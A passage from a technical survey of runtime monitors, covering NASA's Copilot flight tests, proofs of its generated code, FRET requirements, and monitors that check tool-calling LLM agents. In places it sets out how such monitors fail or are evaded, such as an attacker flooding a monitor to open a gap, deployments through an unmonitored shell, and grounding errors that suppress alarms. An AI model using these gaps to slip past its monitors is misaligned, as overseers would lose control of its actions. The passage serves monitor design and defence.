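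Agents on different machines have no common clock precise enough to order their calls. A monitor can still use causal order, which Leslie Lamport described in 1978. One event causally precedes another if the same agent carried them out in that order, or if a chain of messages leads from the first to the second. If neither holds, a monitor cannot establish their order from the messages. A cautious version of Rule A would therefore allow a deployment only if every known edit causally precedes a passing test and that test causally precedes the deployment. The survey *SoK* mentions work on "causal past" logics for distributed agent workflows, which are meant for rules of this kind.

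Sending every call through one gateway is simpler and restores a single order of approval, but the gateway becomes a single point of failure. The flight experiment had the same weakness, since one master hardware clock synchronized all its monitors.

### When events arrive faster than the monitor can handle them

If a wrapper holds each call until the monitor gives its verdict, a slow monitor only slows the agent down. Events that the monitor can only observe, such as status reports from remote agents, keep arriving while it is busy. They have to wait in a queue, and a monitor with fixed memory needs a queue of fixed length.

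Suppose the monitor handles 1,000 events a second, the queue holds 1,000 events, and 3,000 events arrive evenly over one second. The queue is full after half a second. By the end of the second, the monitor has handled 1,000 events, another 1,000 are waiting and 1,000 are lost. The verdict on the last event in the queue comes about a second late. A longer queue would lose fewer events but delay the verdicts further.

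The software that delivers the events should at least record what it lost. Ferrando's framework for monitoring agents tracks timeouts, late responses and dropped deliveries (none occurred in his timing runs). Numbering the events also lets the monitor detect losses, because a jump from 41 to 45 means that three events are missing.

Some monitors deliberately drop events to stay within a time budget. In *Software Monitoring with Controllable Overhead*, Huang, Seyster and colleagues let the user set a target for how much monitoring may slow a program. With a target of 10 per cent, a program that takes 100 seconds without monitoring should finish within 110. A controller measures the overhead during the run, switches monitoring off when the overhead approaches the target and switches it on again when the overhead has fallen. This limits only the average overhead, so a single step can still take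 a long time, and the method gives no worst-case execution time.

How much missed events matter depends on what the monitor is checking. Huang and colleagues estimated the range of values that a program's integer variables take, and with a 10 per cent target their results were typically at least 90 per cent accurate. Successive values of a variable tend to be close together, so one value is a good guide to the next. For Rule A, however, missing a single edit can reverse the verdict. The simpler of the two controllers may also undersample rare events, which are often the important ones for an agent, such as deployments and payments. The other controller divides the budget among the sources of events to give each a fair share.

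### Estimating what happened in a gap

Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues (2011), in *Runtime Verification with State Estimation*, calculate the probability that a rule still holds after the monitor has missed events. They first use complete traces to learn a hidden Markov model of the system, which moves between unobserved states and produces events with a certain probability in each. During the run, the algorithm keeps a probability for every combination of a model state and a monitor state. An observed event moves the monitor as usual. At a gap, the algorithm weights every event that might have occurred by its probability.

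A simplified case with Rule A shows the effect. Suppose every event is an edit with probability 0.2 and a passing test with probability 0.05, independently of the events before it. If p is the probability that `ok` is true, one missing event changes it to

p × 0.8 + (1 − p) × 0.05

Starting from certainty, p falls to 0.8 after one missing event, 0.65 after two and 0.54 after three.

Stoller and colleagues tested the method on simulated logs from a Mars rover. The rule was that every command must eventually succeed, with no failure reported in between. They replaced 47 per cent of the events with gaps and grouped the traces by their estimated probability of satisfying the rule. They then compared each group's estimate with the share of its traces that did satisfy it. The average difference was 0.02, compared with 0.31 for a monitor that ignored the gaps.

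The test conditions favoured the algorithm. It knew where each gap was and how long it lasted, and the experimenters used the complete logs to assign each gap to the right command. The model had also learned from traces produced by the same simulator. An agent's behaviour, however, changes when its operator replaces the language model, and an agent that follows an attacker's planted instructions may behave unlike anything in the earlier traces. The attacker might also flood the monitor to create a gap and act during it.

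The estimates are more useful for deciding where to use limited monitoring resources. In a later project, also titled *Runtime Verification with State Estimation*, Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues predict which monitors are most likely to encounter a violation soon and use these predictions to help control the overhead.

### Which verdict a gap still allows

A probability of 0.54 is not a verdict. After a gap, a monitor may report "satisfied" or "violated" only if the answer is the same for every sequence of events that could have filled the gap. Otherwise the verdict is not yet decided, and it may stay that way. The four running rules lose different amounts of information; for the three safety rules, the position after a gap of unknown length is:

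| Rule | What the monitor can still decide | What restores full verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A (tests before deployment) | Nothing about the next deployment | An observed edit or passing test |
| Rule B (3 messages in 5 steps) | A violation, if it observes 4 messages within 5 steps | Five observed steps in a row |
| Rule C (revoked credentials) | A violation, if the credential was revoked before the gap | A complete list from the service that issues credentials |

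None of this detects violations that occurred during the gap. If the agent deployed untested code while the monitor was missing events, the next passing test makes later verdicts reliable, but that deployment remains undetected.

In Copilot, two bits are enough to handle gaps in Rule A. Let `gap` be true when events went missing just before the present step:

```haskell
sure     = not edit && (passed || (sureBefore && not gap))
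possible = not edit && (passed || possibleBefore || gap)

sureBefore     = [False] ++ sure
possibleBefore = [False] ++ possible
```

A deployment complies if `sure` is true and breaks the rule if `possible` is false. If only `possible` is true, the monitor cannot determine whether it complies. An operator who also wants to block these uncertain deployments can use `sure` alone, which can cause false alarms but avoids missed violations from then on.

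Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Zonotope Reduction*, make the same choice for imprecise sensors. Their monitor keeps a simulated robot arm out of a forbidden region by tracking the set of all positions that fit the measurements. An exact description of this set would grow without limit, so the monitor regularly replaces it with a simpler set that contains it. The monitor therefore can't miss a violation as long as measurement errors stay within their stated limits, but it raises false alarms when the larger set touches the region and the arm does not. The false-alarm rate was about 30 per cent with the best single method of simplifying the set, and about 2 per cent when the monitor switched between methods during the run.

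### A monitor's cost compared with the model's

For most software agents, the monitor's running time is negligible. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) measured 3.75 seconds per step for an agent built on GPT-5.5, and *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* reports 4.3 seconds of text generation per step for Step-3.7-Flash. Guards that are language models take a noticeable fraction of that time. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) first runs fixed checks that take under 10 milliseconds for a whole trace, and calls a model as judge for only 3.1 per cent of decisions. The figures below come from different machines, so only their orders of magnitude are comparable.

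| What was timed | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Pattern-based check of a prompt (*Autonomous Topology Mutation*) | 0.24 |
| Overhead of adding one monitor to a tool call (Ferrando) | 0.28 |
| Llama Guard 3, a small safety model (*SAFETY SENTRY*) | 150 |
| A language model as judge (*Agent-Sentry*) | 1,200 |
| A guard model that also gives reasons (*SAFETY SENTRY*) | 1,570 |
| One step of the GPT-5.5 agent itself (*SAFETY SENTRY*) | 3,750 |

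Ferrando's figure is for a monitor that answers immediately, so it includes the overhead of the Python framework but not the time to evaluate a rule. With eight such monitors, the overhead rose to 0.87 milliseconds. A compiled Copilot step for Rule A adds only a few operations. Even with eight monitors, the overhead is less than 1/4,000 of the time GPT-5.5 takes to produce its next action.

Published measurements differ on whether the model or its tools take up most of a run. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* reports that tools take 54 to 73 per cent of the time, whereas *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that the model takes 71 to 98 per cent. The tasks differ, and an agent that runs a lot of code spends longer in its tools. The monitor is a tiny part of the total whichever takes longer.

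Hard real-time guarantees matter when the monitored system keeps running while the monitor computes its verdict. Krsmanović and colleagues' robot arm, for example, produces a reading every 100 milliseconds and keeps moving in the meantime, so an agent that steers such a machine needs a monitor with a proven worst-case time. Low delay is enough when a wrapper can hold the action back, as with a deployment or an email, because a verdict that takes 50 milliseconds instead of 1 does no harm. The operator still has to choose what happens if no verdict arrives.

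Even on a server, a delay between the monitor's verdict and the tool's effect can make the verdict out of date. Suppose a rule allows exporting data only within 24 hours of the user's consent. If an approved export waits a minute in a queue, the consent may expire before the data leaves. The wrapper should therefore run the monitor immediately before it releases the call.

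## Flight tests of Copilot and the proof that its generated code is correct

Copilot monitors first flew on small research aircraft to test whether such monitors could work on real hardware. Later monitors flew on NASA drones as critical software that safety officials had to approve, so the Copilot team needed evidence that the generated C code was correct.

### Five pitot tubes and one lying computer

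A pitot tube measures air pressure, and a flight computer derives airspeed from the difference between total and static pressure. Pike and colleagues chose airspeed for their main experiment because pitot tubes had contributed to several airliner accidents, including the Air France crash of 2009. They put five tubes on the wings of an Edge 540 subscale aircraft and connected them to four microcontrollers running at 72 MHz. All four controllers read one shared tube, and each also read a tube of its own. The monitors sampled these readings 16 times a second.

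Four is the smallest number of computers that can tolerate one Byzantine fault, in which a faulty computer tells different things to different neighbours. In every round, each controller's monitor did the following:

1. It sent its two readings to the other three controllers and passed on the readings it received from them.
2. It then held three copies of every other controller's readings, one direct and two relayed, and took a majority vote on each.
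3. For the shared tube, it took its own reading and the three voted ones, removed the highest and the lowest, and averaged the other two.
4. It took the median of five values: this average, its own tube's reading and the voted readings of the other three tubes.

The relaying in the first step prevents a faulty controller from making the others disagree. If it sends a different pressure to each of the three working controllers, they exchange what they received, so they all hold the same three numbers and draw the same conclusion.

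Pike and colleagues flew the aircraft five times with one controller sending random, inconsistent pressures, and they blocked some of the tubes with a cap and sticky tape. They also made two control flights with all the tubes open. Their logs show four situations:

| Blocked tubes | Good tubes | Result at the three honest controllers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | The vote masked the lying controller |
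| One capped | 4 | The vote masked both faults |
| One capped, one taped | 3 | The vote masked all the faults |
| One capped, two taped | 2 | All three agreed on a wrong value |

The result in the last row follows from taking the median of the five values. If at least three values are good, the median is either one of them or lies between two of them. With three tubes blocked, at most two values are good, and the median can come from a blocked tube. Even two blocked tubes may have been close to the limit, because the tube of the controller that sent false values could count as a third bad value.

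The monitors in the last situation ran correctly and on time, and their communication worked, but their agreement showed only that they had processed the same inputs in the same way. The same applies to an agent's monitors. If a faulty wrapper reports "tests passed" whenever the test runner starts, ten copies of the monitor for Rule A (deploy only if the tests have passed since the last edit) will all approve the same untested deployment. A second source for the event, such as the build server's own record, would help more than extra monitors.

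### Radio packets that contain other packets

The 2011 report also describes monitors for MAVLink, a protocol for messages between small aircraft and ground stations. A MAVLink packet begins with a fixed start byte, includes its length and ends with a checksum. The start byte can also occur inside a packet, followed by bytes that happen to form a valid length and checksum. Pike and colleagues call this a ghost packet. A receiver that loses the radio link and reconnects in the middle of a packet might accept the ghost packet as a real command.

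The monitor reads one byte per step and raises an alarm when a valid packet begins before the previous one has ended. It found 32 ghost packets in about 660 megabytes of logs from several months of ground tests with an autopilot. This result depends on the monitor starting at a real packet, because if it starts at a ghost, it can flag the next real packet as the false one.

The longest possible packet has 263 bytes, so the monitor keeps a buffer of 263 values. It checks each packet 263 bytes after the packet's first byte, even if the packet is short.

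Pike and colleagues then ran MAVLink monitors on a small computer beside the autopilot during three flights. The monitors picked out the position messages and logged the aircraft's path. On one flight, the path had small steps because the GPS receiver was losing track and updating its position less often. The researchers never found the cause of the disturbance.

These flights showed that the generated code could run on board and that voting could be added to a system that lacked it. They did not measure how often a monitor would detect a fault that nobody had deliberately introduced.

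The generated C code was also long. About 200 lines of Copilot for the airspeed monitor became nearly 4,000 lines of C, and about 300 lines for MAVLink became 2,500. A person can read the C code for Rule A, but checking 4,000 generated lines after every change to the specification would be tedious.

### From research flights to critical software

Goodloe, Scott and Perez acknowledge in *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification* that the team never presented these early monitors to flight safety officials as protection against an identified hazard. Flight engineers found the framework clumsy. Embedded programs keep most of their data in C structures and arrays, which Copilot could not read, so researchers wrote custom code for each monitor. The team rewrote most of the framework, and Copilot 3 can read structures and arrays.

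The rewrite made it easier to connect monitors to the Core Flight System, a NASA framework in which separate applications exchange messages. Perez and colleagues wrote the connection by hand in 2020. Their application subscribed to the relevant messages, copied their data into the monitor's input variables, then called the `step` function and logged any violation. They used it in simulation to monitor ICAROUS, NASA software that steers drones away from other aircraft.

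Engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center later asked whether Copilot could help protect drone flights against unsafe actions. They built a monitoring application that received status messages from the drone's other components and warned before the drone changed to a dangerous flight mode, such as autopilot without a GPS signal. Scott and colleagues report that these monitors flew, but don't give the number of flights or warnings.

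NASA sorts its software into classes with different development rules. Copilot is Class D, the class for research and technology software. The drone monitors were critical flight software and had to meet the stricter rules of Class C, which covers software for aeronautic vehicles and mission support. A Class D tool may generate Class C code, but the code needs its own evidence. These are NASA's internal rules, separate from approval by the Federal Aviation Administration.

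To justify flying the monitors, the team supplied three kinds of evidence:

- a proof that the generated C code was correct, produced by a tool called CopilotVerifier;
- evidence that the monitors' time and memory were bounded, from randomised tests and tools that measure memory use;
- evidence that the monitors would not crash or raise exceptions, also from randomised tests.

The timing evidence is weaker than the proof, because tests cannot replace a worst-case analysis of the code on the drone's hardware.

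### A faithful translation of the wrong rule

Scott and colleagues distinguish validation, which checks whether the specification expresses what its author meant, from verification, which checks whether the C code does what the specification requires. A monitor can pass either check and fail the other.

One of the rules for ICAROUS shows how. Perez and colleagues wanted to check that ICAROUS had detected conflicting traffic a few samples before it engaged. With shorter names, the condition for an alarm is:

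```haskell
engaged && alwaysBeen 3 5 clock 1 (conflicts == 0)
```

The condition is true when ICAROUS is engaged and the number of conflicts was zero from 5 samples ago to 3 samples ago. But `engaged` is true for as long as ICAROUS stays engaged, not only when it starts. The monitor therefore raises a false alarm if ICAROUS engages correctly, the other aircraft passes, and ICAROUS is still engaged five samples after the conflict count falls to zero. It repeats the alarm at every step until ICAROUS disengages or a new conflict appears. To match the description in words, the condition should apply only in the step where `engaged` becomes true.

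The generated C code would reproduce this behaviour exactly, so a proof about the code would succeed.

### How CopilotVerifier matches streams with C

CopilotVerifier checks the compiler's output after each compilation, a method called translation validation. The alternative, proving once that the compiler is correct for every possible specification, is more work. Scott and colleagues built CopilotVerifier in just under a year, on top of existing software.

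The verifier turns both programs into logical formulas. One component encodes the meaning of the Copilot streams. The C compiler Clang translates the generated code into LLVM bitcode, a simpler intermediate language. A symbolic simulator called Crucible then runs the bitcode with unknowns in place of numbers. The verifier passes the resulting goals to an SMT solver, which searches for values that would make a goal false. If no such values exist, the goal is proved.

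The verifier has to relate each endless stream to its ring buffer in the C code. Let s(n) be the stream's value at step n, counted from 0. Let the buffer `buf` have length k, and let `idx` mark its oldest value. The programs match at step n if

s(n + i) = buf[(idx + i) mod k] for every i from 0 to k − 1

The thermostat, which averages five past temperatures, shows how the buffer matches the stream. After one call of `step` with a reading of 38.2 °C, the buffer holds 38.2, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5 and the index points to the second place. Reading from there and wrapping around to the start gives 19.5 four times and then 38.2, which are the next five values of the stream.

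The verifier proves that this match holds throughout every run, in two parts.

The buffer's initial values must equal the first values of the stream. For the thermostat, checking this takes five proof goals, each comparing 19.5 with 19.5.

To check one transition, the verifier assumes that the programs match at an arbitrary step, advances both by one step, and checks that they still match. It treats the stored values and the new input as unknowns, so the proof covers every case. Four of the thermostat's five values were already in the buffer, so the verifier mainly has to show that both programs compute the same new temperature.

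The transition proof for the thermostat has 44 goals. Ten compare stored values, 30 check that the C code never reads or writes outside its array, and four concern the triggers `heaton` and `heatoff`. Both programs must call each trigger in the same cases and with the same argument. (A sample log in the same paper shows 14 transition goals, which is the total without the 30 array checks, but Scott and colleagues do not explain the difference.)

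Together, the two parts form a proof by induction. The programs match at the start, and every step preserves the match, so they match after any number of steps. Rule A is small enough to check by hand because its monitor has only one stored bit and three inputs, `edit`, `passed` and `deploy`, which makes 16 combinations. If the C code stores the right new bit and calls the trigger correctly in all 16, it is correct for runs of any length.

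Scott and colleagues also verified a monitor that uses the positions and speeds of a drone and another aircraft to calculate whether they are too close or soon will be. All the monitor's streams are inputs, so the C code has no buffers, and the only substantial thing to prove was that the Copilot program and the C code raise the alarm in the same cases. The solver proved this in less than a second.

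### The bugs it found

During development, the team ran the verifier on examples from Copilot's test suite and found several bugs in the compiler. Some made the generated C access memory outside a buffer. Others made the compiler produce invalid C, or C that behaved differently from the specification. For instance, the function `signum` should return 1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers and 0 for zero, but the generated C returned 1 for zero. A monitor that used `signum` to check whether a drone was climbing would have treated level flight as a climb. The developers have fixed all of these bugs.

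The verifier also finds operations in the specification that can go wrong. For example, if a specification adds 1 to a signed 32-bit input, the sum overflows when the input has its largest possible value, and the C standard does not define what happens then. By default, the proof fails. The user can declare that the input never reaches this value and tell the verifier to assume it, but the surrounding program must then ensure that this is true. In another mode, the verifier proves only that the specification and the C code fail on the same inputs.

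Some correct monitors also fail the check. Suppose a monitor reads a two-element array using a stored index that alternates between 1 and 0. The index is always valid, but the transition proof starts from arbitrary stored values, including an index of 7. The user therefore has to declare that the index stays below 2. The verifier assumes this without proving it, so a false declaration would undermine the proof.

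### What the proof takes on trust

The proof is only as good as the components on which it depends:

| Component | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Clang | It translates the C code faithfully, and later optimisation does not change the code's behaviour |
| Crucible | Its model of LLVM bitcode is accurate |
| The encoding of Copilot | The formulas express what the streams mean |
| The SMT solver | It never accepts a false goal |
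| The user's trigger functions | They do not change the monitor's memory or cause undefined behaviour |
| Floating-point arithmetic | The same operations in the same order give the same results in both programs |

The verifier always uses Clang with optimisation switched off, because an optimiser may replace a buffer of length one, such as the one in Rule A's monitor, with a plain variable, leaving the verifier no array to compare. An operator who later compiles the code with optimisation runs a program that the verifier has not checked, and relies on Clang to preserve the code's behaviour. CompCert, a C compiler with its own proof of correctness, could remove this dependence. The Copilot developers have experimented with it and plan to return to it.

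The trigger functions are a more likely source of trouble for agents, because each operator writes their own. If the function for Rule A overruns its text buffer while writing a log entry, it could overwrite the bit that records whether the tests have passed, and the proof would not cover any later verdict.

SMT solvers have limited support for floating-point numbers, so the verifier normally leaves the operations uninterpreted. It proves that both programs multiply and subtract the same numbers in the same order, without examining the results. The proof can therefore fail because of harmless differences. For example, if the thermostat's author has Copilot divide 150 by 255 as streams, Clang calculates the quotient in advance, and the two programs no longer contain the same operations. An optional mode gives basic arithmetic its standard meaning, but it stops if the specification uses a function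 such as sine.

A successful proof also doesn't show that the arithmetic makes sense. For example, Pike and colleagues give a rule that an engine must shut off after a sudden rise in temperature. If the sensor returns "not a number", every comparison with it is false, so the monitor reports no violation even though the C code matches the specification exactly.

Scott and colleagues want human auditors to be able to follow the argument. The verifier can print each goal's formula with a description in words, and the user can arrange the goals in a diagram that leads from the overall claim down to the solver's answers. The team had not yet settled on a form that auditors would accept.

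### Random tests, bounded checks and other proofs

The Copilot team had used other checks for years. QuickCheck, a testing library, generated random specifications and compared the output of the C code with that of Copilot's interpreter, over ten steps by default. By 2011, Pike and colleagues had tested millions of specifications this way. Copilot 3 had a similar test suite, yet the verifier found bugs in its compiler. Scott and colleagues doubt that random testing would have caught some of the memory errors.

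The 2011 version also used CBMC, a model checker for C programs. Copilot could generate C code in two ways at the time, and CBMC checked that both versions gave the same results for all possible inputs over a fixed number of steps, ten by default. The computation required grew exponentially with the number of steps. The MAVLink monitor needs 263 steps to fill its buffer once, so a ten-step check would never reach an error that occurs when the buffer wraps round. The check would also miss a mistake that both code generators shared, because it never compared either version with the specification.

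| Method | What it compares | What a success covers |
|---|---|---|
| QuickCheck | Interpreter and C code | The random cases tested |
| CBMC | Two versions of the C code | All inputs, for a fixed number of steps |
| CopilotVerifier | Specification and C code | All inputs and any number of steps, for one monitor |
| Vélus | Source program and assembly code | Every program the compiler accepts |

Vélus is a compiler for Lustre, one of the languages that inspired Copilot. Its developers proved it correct with a proof assistant, which requires people to construct much of the proof by hand. The proof covers the whole translation to assembly code, so it doesn't depend on Clang. Scott and colleagues judged that adapting this work to Copilot would take considerable resources.

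*Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications* (Finkbeiner, Oswald and colleagues, 2020) also proves each monitor correct separately. Its compiler translates the stream language Lola into Rust and adds annotations that the proof tool Viper can check. Lola's semantics refers to the whole history, but the monitor keeps only a few values, so the annotated program also contains a "ghost memory" that stores every value. Viper proves that the monitor's values always equal the newest entries in the ghost memory. The ghost memory never influences the monitor, so the developer can delete it after the proof.

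The proof covers runs of any length, but finding it can take a long time. For a monitor of a drone's altitude, 20 attempts took a median of 225 seconds. For a monitor of network traffic, the median was about 15 minutes and the slowest attempt took nearly 90. Viper reported that a third specification, which detects the phases of a drone's flight, could divide by zero. After Finkbeiner and colleagues removed the divisions, four attempts succeeded, two had not finished after three hours, and four crashed or ended without a clear answer.

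The solver can take arbitrarily long on CopilotVerifier's proof goals, although CopilotVerifier handled Copilot's whole test suite and both aerospace examples. A team can tolerate this unpredictability because it runs the proof before deployment. It would be more of a nuisance for an operator who changes an agent's rules every day.

### From English requirements to Copilot

None of these proofs would have corrected the ICAROUS rule. NASA's main aid for getting the specification itself right is FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool. Its users write requirements in FRETISH, a restricted form of English in which each part of the sentence has a fixed meaning. Dutle, Titolo and colleagues (2020), in *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight*, use the example of a drone that, while flying, must stay at least 250 feet horizontally or 50 feet vertically from any other aircraft:

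| Field | In this example | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | in flight mode | No |
| Condition | (none) | No |
| Component | the aircraft | Yes |
| "shall" | shall | Yes |
| Timing | always | No |
| Response | satisfy: horizontal distance > 250 or vertical distance > 50 | Yes |

FRET translates the sentence into past-time temporal logic. A second NASA tool, Ogma, turns the formula into a Copilot specification, and Copilot generates the C code. Ogma also writes the application that connects the monitor to the Core Flight System, an application that Perez and colleagues had written by hand. *Monitoring ROS2* (Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) describes how Ogma can do the same for robots that use the Robot Operating System. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) still lists Copilot monitors among FRET's outputs.

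Anyone writing a requirement in the fixed fields must make decisions that ordinary English leaves open. Perez (2023) gives the example that, if the airspeed drops below 100 metres per second in flight, the autopilot shall raise it above 100 in less than 10 seconds, and asks what formula expresses this. The wording leaves unclear whether the requirement is met if the airspeed exceeds 100 for a moment and then falls again, whether it still applies if the aircraft lands within those 10 seconds, and whether it applies at all if the airspeed was already too low when the monitor started.

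To help users find such problems, FRET describes each requirement in words and with a diagram, and its simulator shows how the verdict changes with the inputs. NASA also lists a check that the requirements are consistent with one another. In Copilot's interpreter, users can run the finished specification on invented inputs before generating any C.

### What FRET and Ogma cannot check

These tools can show the author what a sentence means, but only a person can decide whether that is the right requirement. Even the separation example contains a slip. "At least 250 feet" includes exactly 250, but the response field demands more than 250, so an aircraft exactly 250 feet away at the same altitude satisfies the English sentence and violates the formal one. This hardly matters for a measured distance, but it matters for a count, since the same slip in Rule B would forbid the third message in five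 steps instead of the fourth.

Conditions can cause a more serious misunderstanding. Dutle and colleagues describe a conditional requirement as relevant from the point where its condition becomes true. Suppose an operator requires an answer within 20 steps when an agent requests approval, and the agent makes two requests in consecutive steps. The input `request` is true in both steps but becomes true only in the first, so the second request doesn't start its own deadline. If nobody answers the second request, the monitor can fail to report it. An operator who tests the rule only with well-spaced requests will not notice this problem.

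*FRETting about Requirements* (2021) describes an aircraft engine controller for which an industrial partner supplied 14 requirements in English and 20 abstract test cases. The researchers translated the requirements into FRETISH, and the partner's staff reviewed the translations in meetings and resolved ambiguities. Simulation supports such a review but does not replace it, because reviewers see only the runs they think of trying. For example, someone who doesn't think to simulate an edit during a test run will not discover that Rule A permits deployment afterwards.

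Each step from the English sentence to the running monitor also rests on different evidence:

| Step | Who or what carries it out | Evidence that it is right |
|---|---|---|
| English to FRETISH | A person | Review and simulation |
| FRETISH to temporal logic | FRET | In 2020, systematic tests on traces up to a certain length |
| Temporal logic to Copilot | Ogma | Outside CopilotVerifier's proof |
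| Copilot to C | Copilot's compiler | CopilotVerifier's proof |
| C to machine code | A C compiler | Trust in the compiler |
| Real signals to the monitor's inputs | Ogma's application or hand-written code | Tests of the complete system |

When Dutle and colleagues wrote their paper, a proof that FRET's formulas mean the same as the FRETISH sentences was still in progress. According to NASA's instructions for Ogma, the tool can also have an outside program, even a language model, do its part of the translation. CopilotVerifier would then prove only that the C code matches the resulting specification.

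Somebody has to connect each name used in FRET, such as `horizontal_intruder_distance`, to a real signal in the drone, and this step is easy to overlook. Dutle and colleagues proposed listing all the signals available in ICAROUS, with their types, and letting users choose only from that list. They also wanted to generate some requirements automatically from existing settings, so that a maximum altitude in the configuration file would become a rule with the same limit. Both measures would prevent rules about signals that do not exist.

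Neither prevents a signal with the right name and type from carrying the wrong quantity. The C compiler and linker can report a missing variable or a wrong type, but they can't distinguish a distance in metres from one in feet, because both are floating-point numbers. If the drone supplies metres to a monitor that expects feet and has a 250-foot threshold, an aircraft 100 metres (328 feet) away at the same altitude triggers a false alarm, because the monitor compares 100 with 250.

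## Monitors for software agents that call tools

Unlike a drone's monitor, which receives numbers, an agent's monitor receives tool names, arguments and free text. Other software has to turn these into true-or-false propositions before a temporal rule can use them. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) calls this step grounding.

No guarantee about a monitor covers grounding, the step that sets the monitor's inputs from what the agent does. Even a Copilot monitor proven correct for Rule A (deploy only if the tests have passed since the last edit) can give a wrong verdict if its input `edit`, `passed` or `deploy` is wrong.

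### Where the inputs of Rule A come from

If the agent can deploy only by calling a tool named `deploy`, the wrapper sets the `deploy` input to true whenever it receives such a call. But many coding agents also have a shell, where `git push production main`, `make release` or a script called `finish.sh` might each deploy code. The tool name identifies all three only as shell calls, so the wrapper would have to parse the command and, for the script, work out what the script does. It is simpler to keep the deployment credentials out of the shell, so that only the `deploy` tool can deploy code.

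`edit` has the same problem, because a code formatter or `sed -i` changes files without any call to an editing tool. Here the wrapper can detect the change without interpreting the command. It computes a hash of the source files (a short fingerprint of their contents) before and after each call, and sets `edit` to true if the hashes differ.

`passed` needs the most interpretation. It should come from the test runner's exit status, but a shell call may return the exit status of something else. If the agent runs `pytest | tee log.txt`, the shell normally returns the status of `tee`, which is zero even when the tests fail. Running `pytest tests/test_login.py` returns zero if the tests in that file pass, even if tests in other files would fail. A dedicated test tool that always runs the full suite and returns a structured result avoids both problems.

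Grounding causes few errors when ordinary code can evaluate the predicates. ContrAgent, a system by Xiao and colleagues, uses a fixed vocabulary of these predicates, including whether the agent called tool T, whether an argument matches a pattern, and how many calls the agent has made so far. When the researchers replayed 5,435 recorded runs that broke a written procedure, ContrAgent caught 75.1 per cent of them. The figure rose only to 75.4 per cent when they replaced the most influential proposition, the success flag of the final action, with its true value. They attribute the remaining misses to requirements that the rules did not cover.

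### Interpreting by keyword or by model

Grounding is less reliable when the tools come from elsewhere and the same rules have to fit all of them. In their offline study, Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools into five risky classes by looking for words in the tools' names, such as "delete" or "purge" for destructive actions. They recognised approvals in the same way, but one of the words they looked for, "ack" (for "acknowledge"), also matched the "slack" in `invite_user_to_slack` and `remove_user_from_slack`. The 595 calls to these tools each counted as an approval, which suppressed every later alarm in the same run. Fixing this error and a similar one with read-only tools raised the share of attacks detected from 61.6 to 70.1 per cent.

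They then compared the corrected keyword list with labels they had assigned by hand to 54 tools, and the two agreed completely on 47. In replays with alternative classifications, the monitor detected between 69.0 and 79.9 per cent of the successful attacks and raised an alarm on between 26.0 and 43.9 per cent of harmless runs. The choice of keywords therefore affects the results about as much as a change to the rules would.

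Comparing the results of several monitors does not reveal such errors, just as it did not reveal the blocked pitot tubes in Copilot's flight tests. On one benchmark, four monitors, including one with a machine-checked proof, flagged the same 347 runs, but all four read the same classified log, so an error in how its events were classified could have affected them all.

Keywords are of little use for propositions that depend on what a text means. In their work on agents for military staff, Kekatos and colleagues describe a medical flight whose manifest still has "cargo" in the cargo field, while the free-text description mentions ammunition. A language model could probably detect the contradiction, but a model call is slow and has no provable worst-case time, so the monitor's bounds no longer hold for the whole check.

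The model's errors can also outlast the step in which they occur. Suppose a model reads test logs for Rule A and misclassifies one failed run in a hundred as a pass. After such an error, the monitor's stored bit stays true until the next edit, so a single misreading can let several deployments through. With 50 failed test runs a day, this would happen about every other day. Misclassifying a pass as a failure does less harm because another test run clears the false alarm.

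One precaution is to keep guesses apart from facts. The framework for military agents does this by using four verdicts instead of three, so that a component that only guesses cannot produce a definite refusal. Another precaution is to give the raw text to a second monitor. Ferrando tested this with a report that contained a secret but was labelled as containing none. The temporal monitor received only the label and let the report through, while a second monitor that searched the text blocked it. The secret was a fixed string, and both monitors would have missed a paraphrase of it.

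### Rule languages and their position in the loop

*AgentSpec* (2025) introduces a language in which each rule has a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, a rule triggered by a financial transaction can check whether the amount exceeds a limit and, if it does, ask the user to confirm. This format suits rules about the current call. Rule A also needs a condition that checks whether the tests have passed since the last edit, so some code has to store that result in a bit. Kekatos and colleagues credit AgentSpec with a formal semantics and some rules that take history into account.

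Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, has predicates for the sequence of calls. `Before` requires an earlier call, and `After` requires a later one. Both can compare arguments, so a rule can require that the logged-in user owns the order the agent is about to open. Rules can also query the tools' own data through functions that the tools' developers supply.

Rule A is harder to express in Agent-C than it looks. `Before` can require that the tests passed at some time before the deployment, but it ignores what happened in between. Consider these two runs, in which repeated calls have identical arguments and results:

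- edit, pass, edit, pass, deploy, edit, pass
- edit, pass, edit, pass, edit, deploy, edit, pass

The first complies with Rule A and the second breaks it. Yet they either both meet or both break any requirement of the form "each call of this kind has a call of that kind before it" or "after it". The author therefore needs a supplied function that returns whether the code has changed since the last passing test, which moves the stored bit of Rule A into the tool.

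ContrAgent uses linear temporal logic on finite traces, which has an "until" operator. Rule A then says that the agent does not deploy until the tests pass, both at the start and again after every edit:

W = (¬deploy U passed) ∨ G ¬deploy

Rule A = W ∧ G (edit → W)

Each ContrAgent rule is a contract with two parts. The assumption is what the agent's environment must provide, such as valid authorisation data, and the guarantee is what the agent must do in return. Reports can therefore distinguish faults in the agent from faults in its environment.

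Ferrando's framework, AgenticRV, has no rule language of its own. It sends each monitor a selection of events in that monitor's format, then translates the monitors' outputs into a shared set of verdicts. In the main experiment, one monitor used temporal logic to require an approval within the last 6 steps and a checkpoint within the last 3 before an agent repaired a system. The other monitor was ordinary code that checked the destination and contents of reports.

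The systems also act at different points:

| System | When the check happens |
|---|---|
| AgentSpec | When a triggering event occurs during the run |
| Agent-C | Before the call runs, as part of generating it |
| ContrAgent | Before the call runs, or afterwards on a recording |
| AgenticRV | Before the call runs, where a wrapper can hold it |
| MonPoly in the offline study | Afterwards, on recordings only |

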